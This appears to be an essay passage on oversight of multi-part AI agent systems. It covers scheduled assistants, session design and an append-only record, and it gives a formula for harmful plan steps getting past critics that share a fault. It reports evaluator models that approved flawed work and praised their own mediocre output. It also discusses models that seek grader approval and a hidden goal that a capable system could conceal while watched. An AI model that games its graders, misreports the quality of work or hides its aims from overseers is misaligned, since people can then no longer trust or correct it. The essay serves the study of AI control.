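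Some arrangements have no planned end. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing* white paper describes conversations that Codex returns to on a schedule. In one example, it checks a user's messages every 30 minutes, looks up the background and drafts replies, but sends nothing without approval. Such a schedule can run until some condition is met, and Codex can change how often it runs as the task develops. The user wrote the aim and each scheduled run repeats it, so Codex doesn't quite have a persistent goal. Most people would still describe it as an assistant trying to keep the user's inbox under control.

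The short sessions may not last, because developers introduced them to work around weaknesses in the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers cleared its context and started a fresh session from a handover file. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the restarts became "dead weight" and the engineers replaced them with one continuous session in which the software summarised older material to save space. With Opus 4.6, the coding component worked for more than two hours without any division into stages. The engineers also found that a separate evaluator was unnecessary on tasks the newer model already did well.

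So developers keep these divisions for as long as they improve the product. Anyone who wants them for safety will eventually have to keep them even when they make the product slower or worse, as Drexler's critics predicted. A safeguard that sacrifices less speed or quality is the record kept by Anthropic's hosted service for long-running work. The service records everything that happens outside the model, and software can add to the record but not alter earlier entries. Inspectors can still use the record when a session lasts all day.

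### An aim that nobody wrote down

A single agent's decisions all come from the same place, so any hidden aim affects all of them. In an open agency, a hidden aim in one component should be visible to the others. Suppose a planner slips a harmful step into a plan, and each of $n$ critics misses it with probability $m$. Let $c$ be the probability that all the critics share the planner's aim, or a blind spot that has the same effect. If the critics are otherwise independent, the step gets through with probability

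$$c+(1-c)\,m^{n}$$

If five critics each miss a fifth of harmful steps and cannot share a fault, one harmful step in 3,125 gets through. If the chance of a shared fault is 10%, about one in ten gets through, and adding five more critics makes almost no difference. If that chance is reduced to 1%, about one in a hundred gets through.

In practice the parts are often copies of one model. Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator were all Claude, and its engineers found that models confidently praise their own mediocre work. A separate evaluator was also inclined to be generous to work by other models. In early runs it found real faults, decided they didn't matter, and approved the work. The engineers corrected much of this over several rounds by reading the evaluator's logs and changing its instructions wherever its judgement differed from their own. The evaluator was lenient and not conspiring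 with the other parts, but shared leniency lets bad plans through just as a conspiracy would. The engineers could correct it because a person could judge the applications independently, which is much harder to do for a plan that no person could have written.

Training can give every copy of a model the same tendency, and no project file would record it. If a model had learned to seek its grader's approval, as the studies of reward-seeking suggest some do, the planner and all its critics would have learned to do so. Copies that each seek approval for their own task don't yet share a plan, but they would all have reason to prefer work that looks good. Using models from different companies would help, but those models probably share some faults too, because companies train on much of the same text by similar methods.

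Developers could test for a hidden goal by changing the written one halfway through a project. They would replace the goal file and delete the progress notes that refer to the old goal. If the goal exists only in the files, the next session should take up the new goal as readily as the first session took up the original. If the system keeps drifting back towards some other result, whichever goal people write down, it is pursuing a goal that isn't in the files. The test would miss a goal that a capable system had reason to hide while people were watching.
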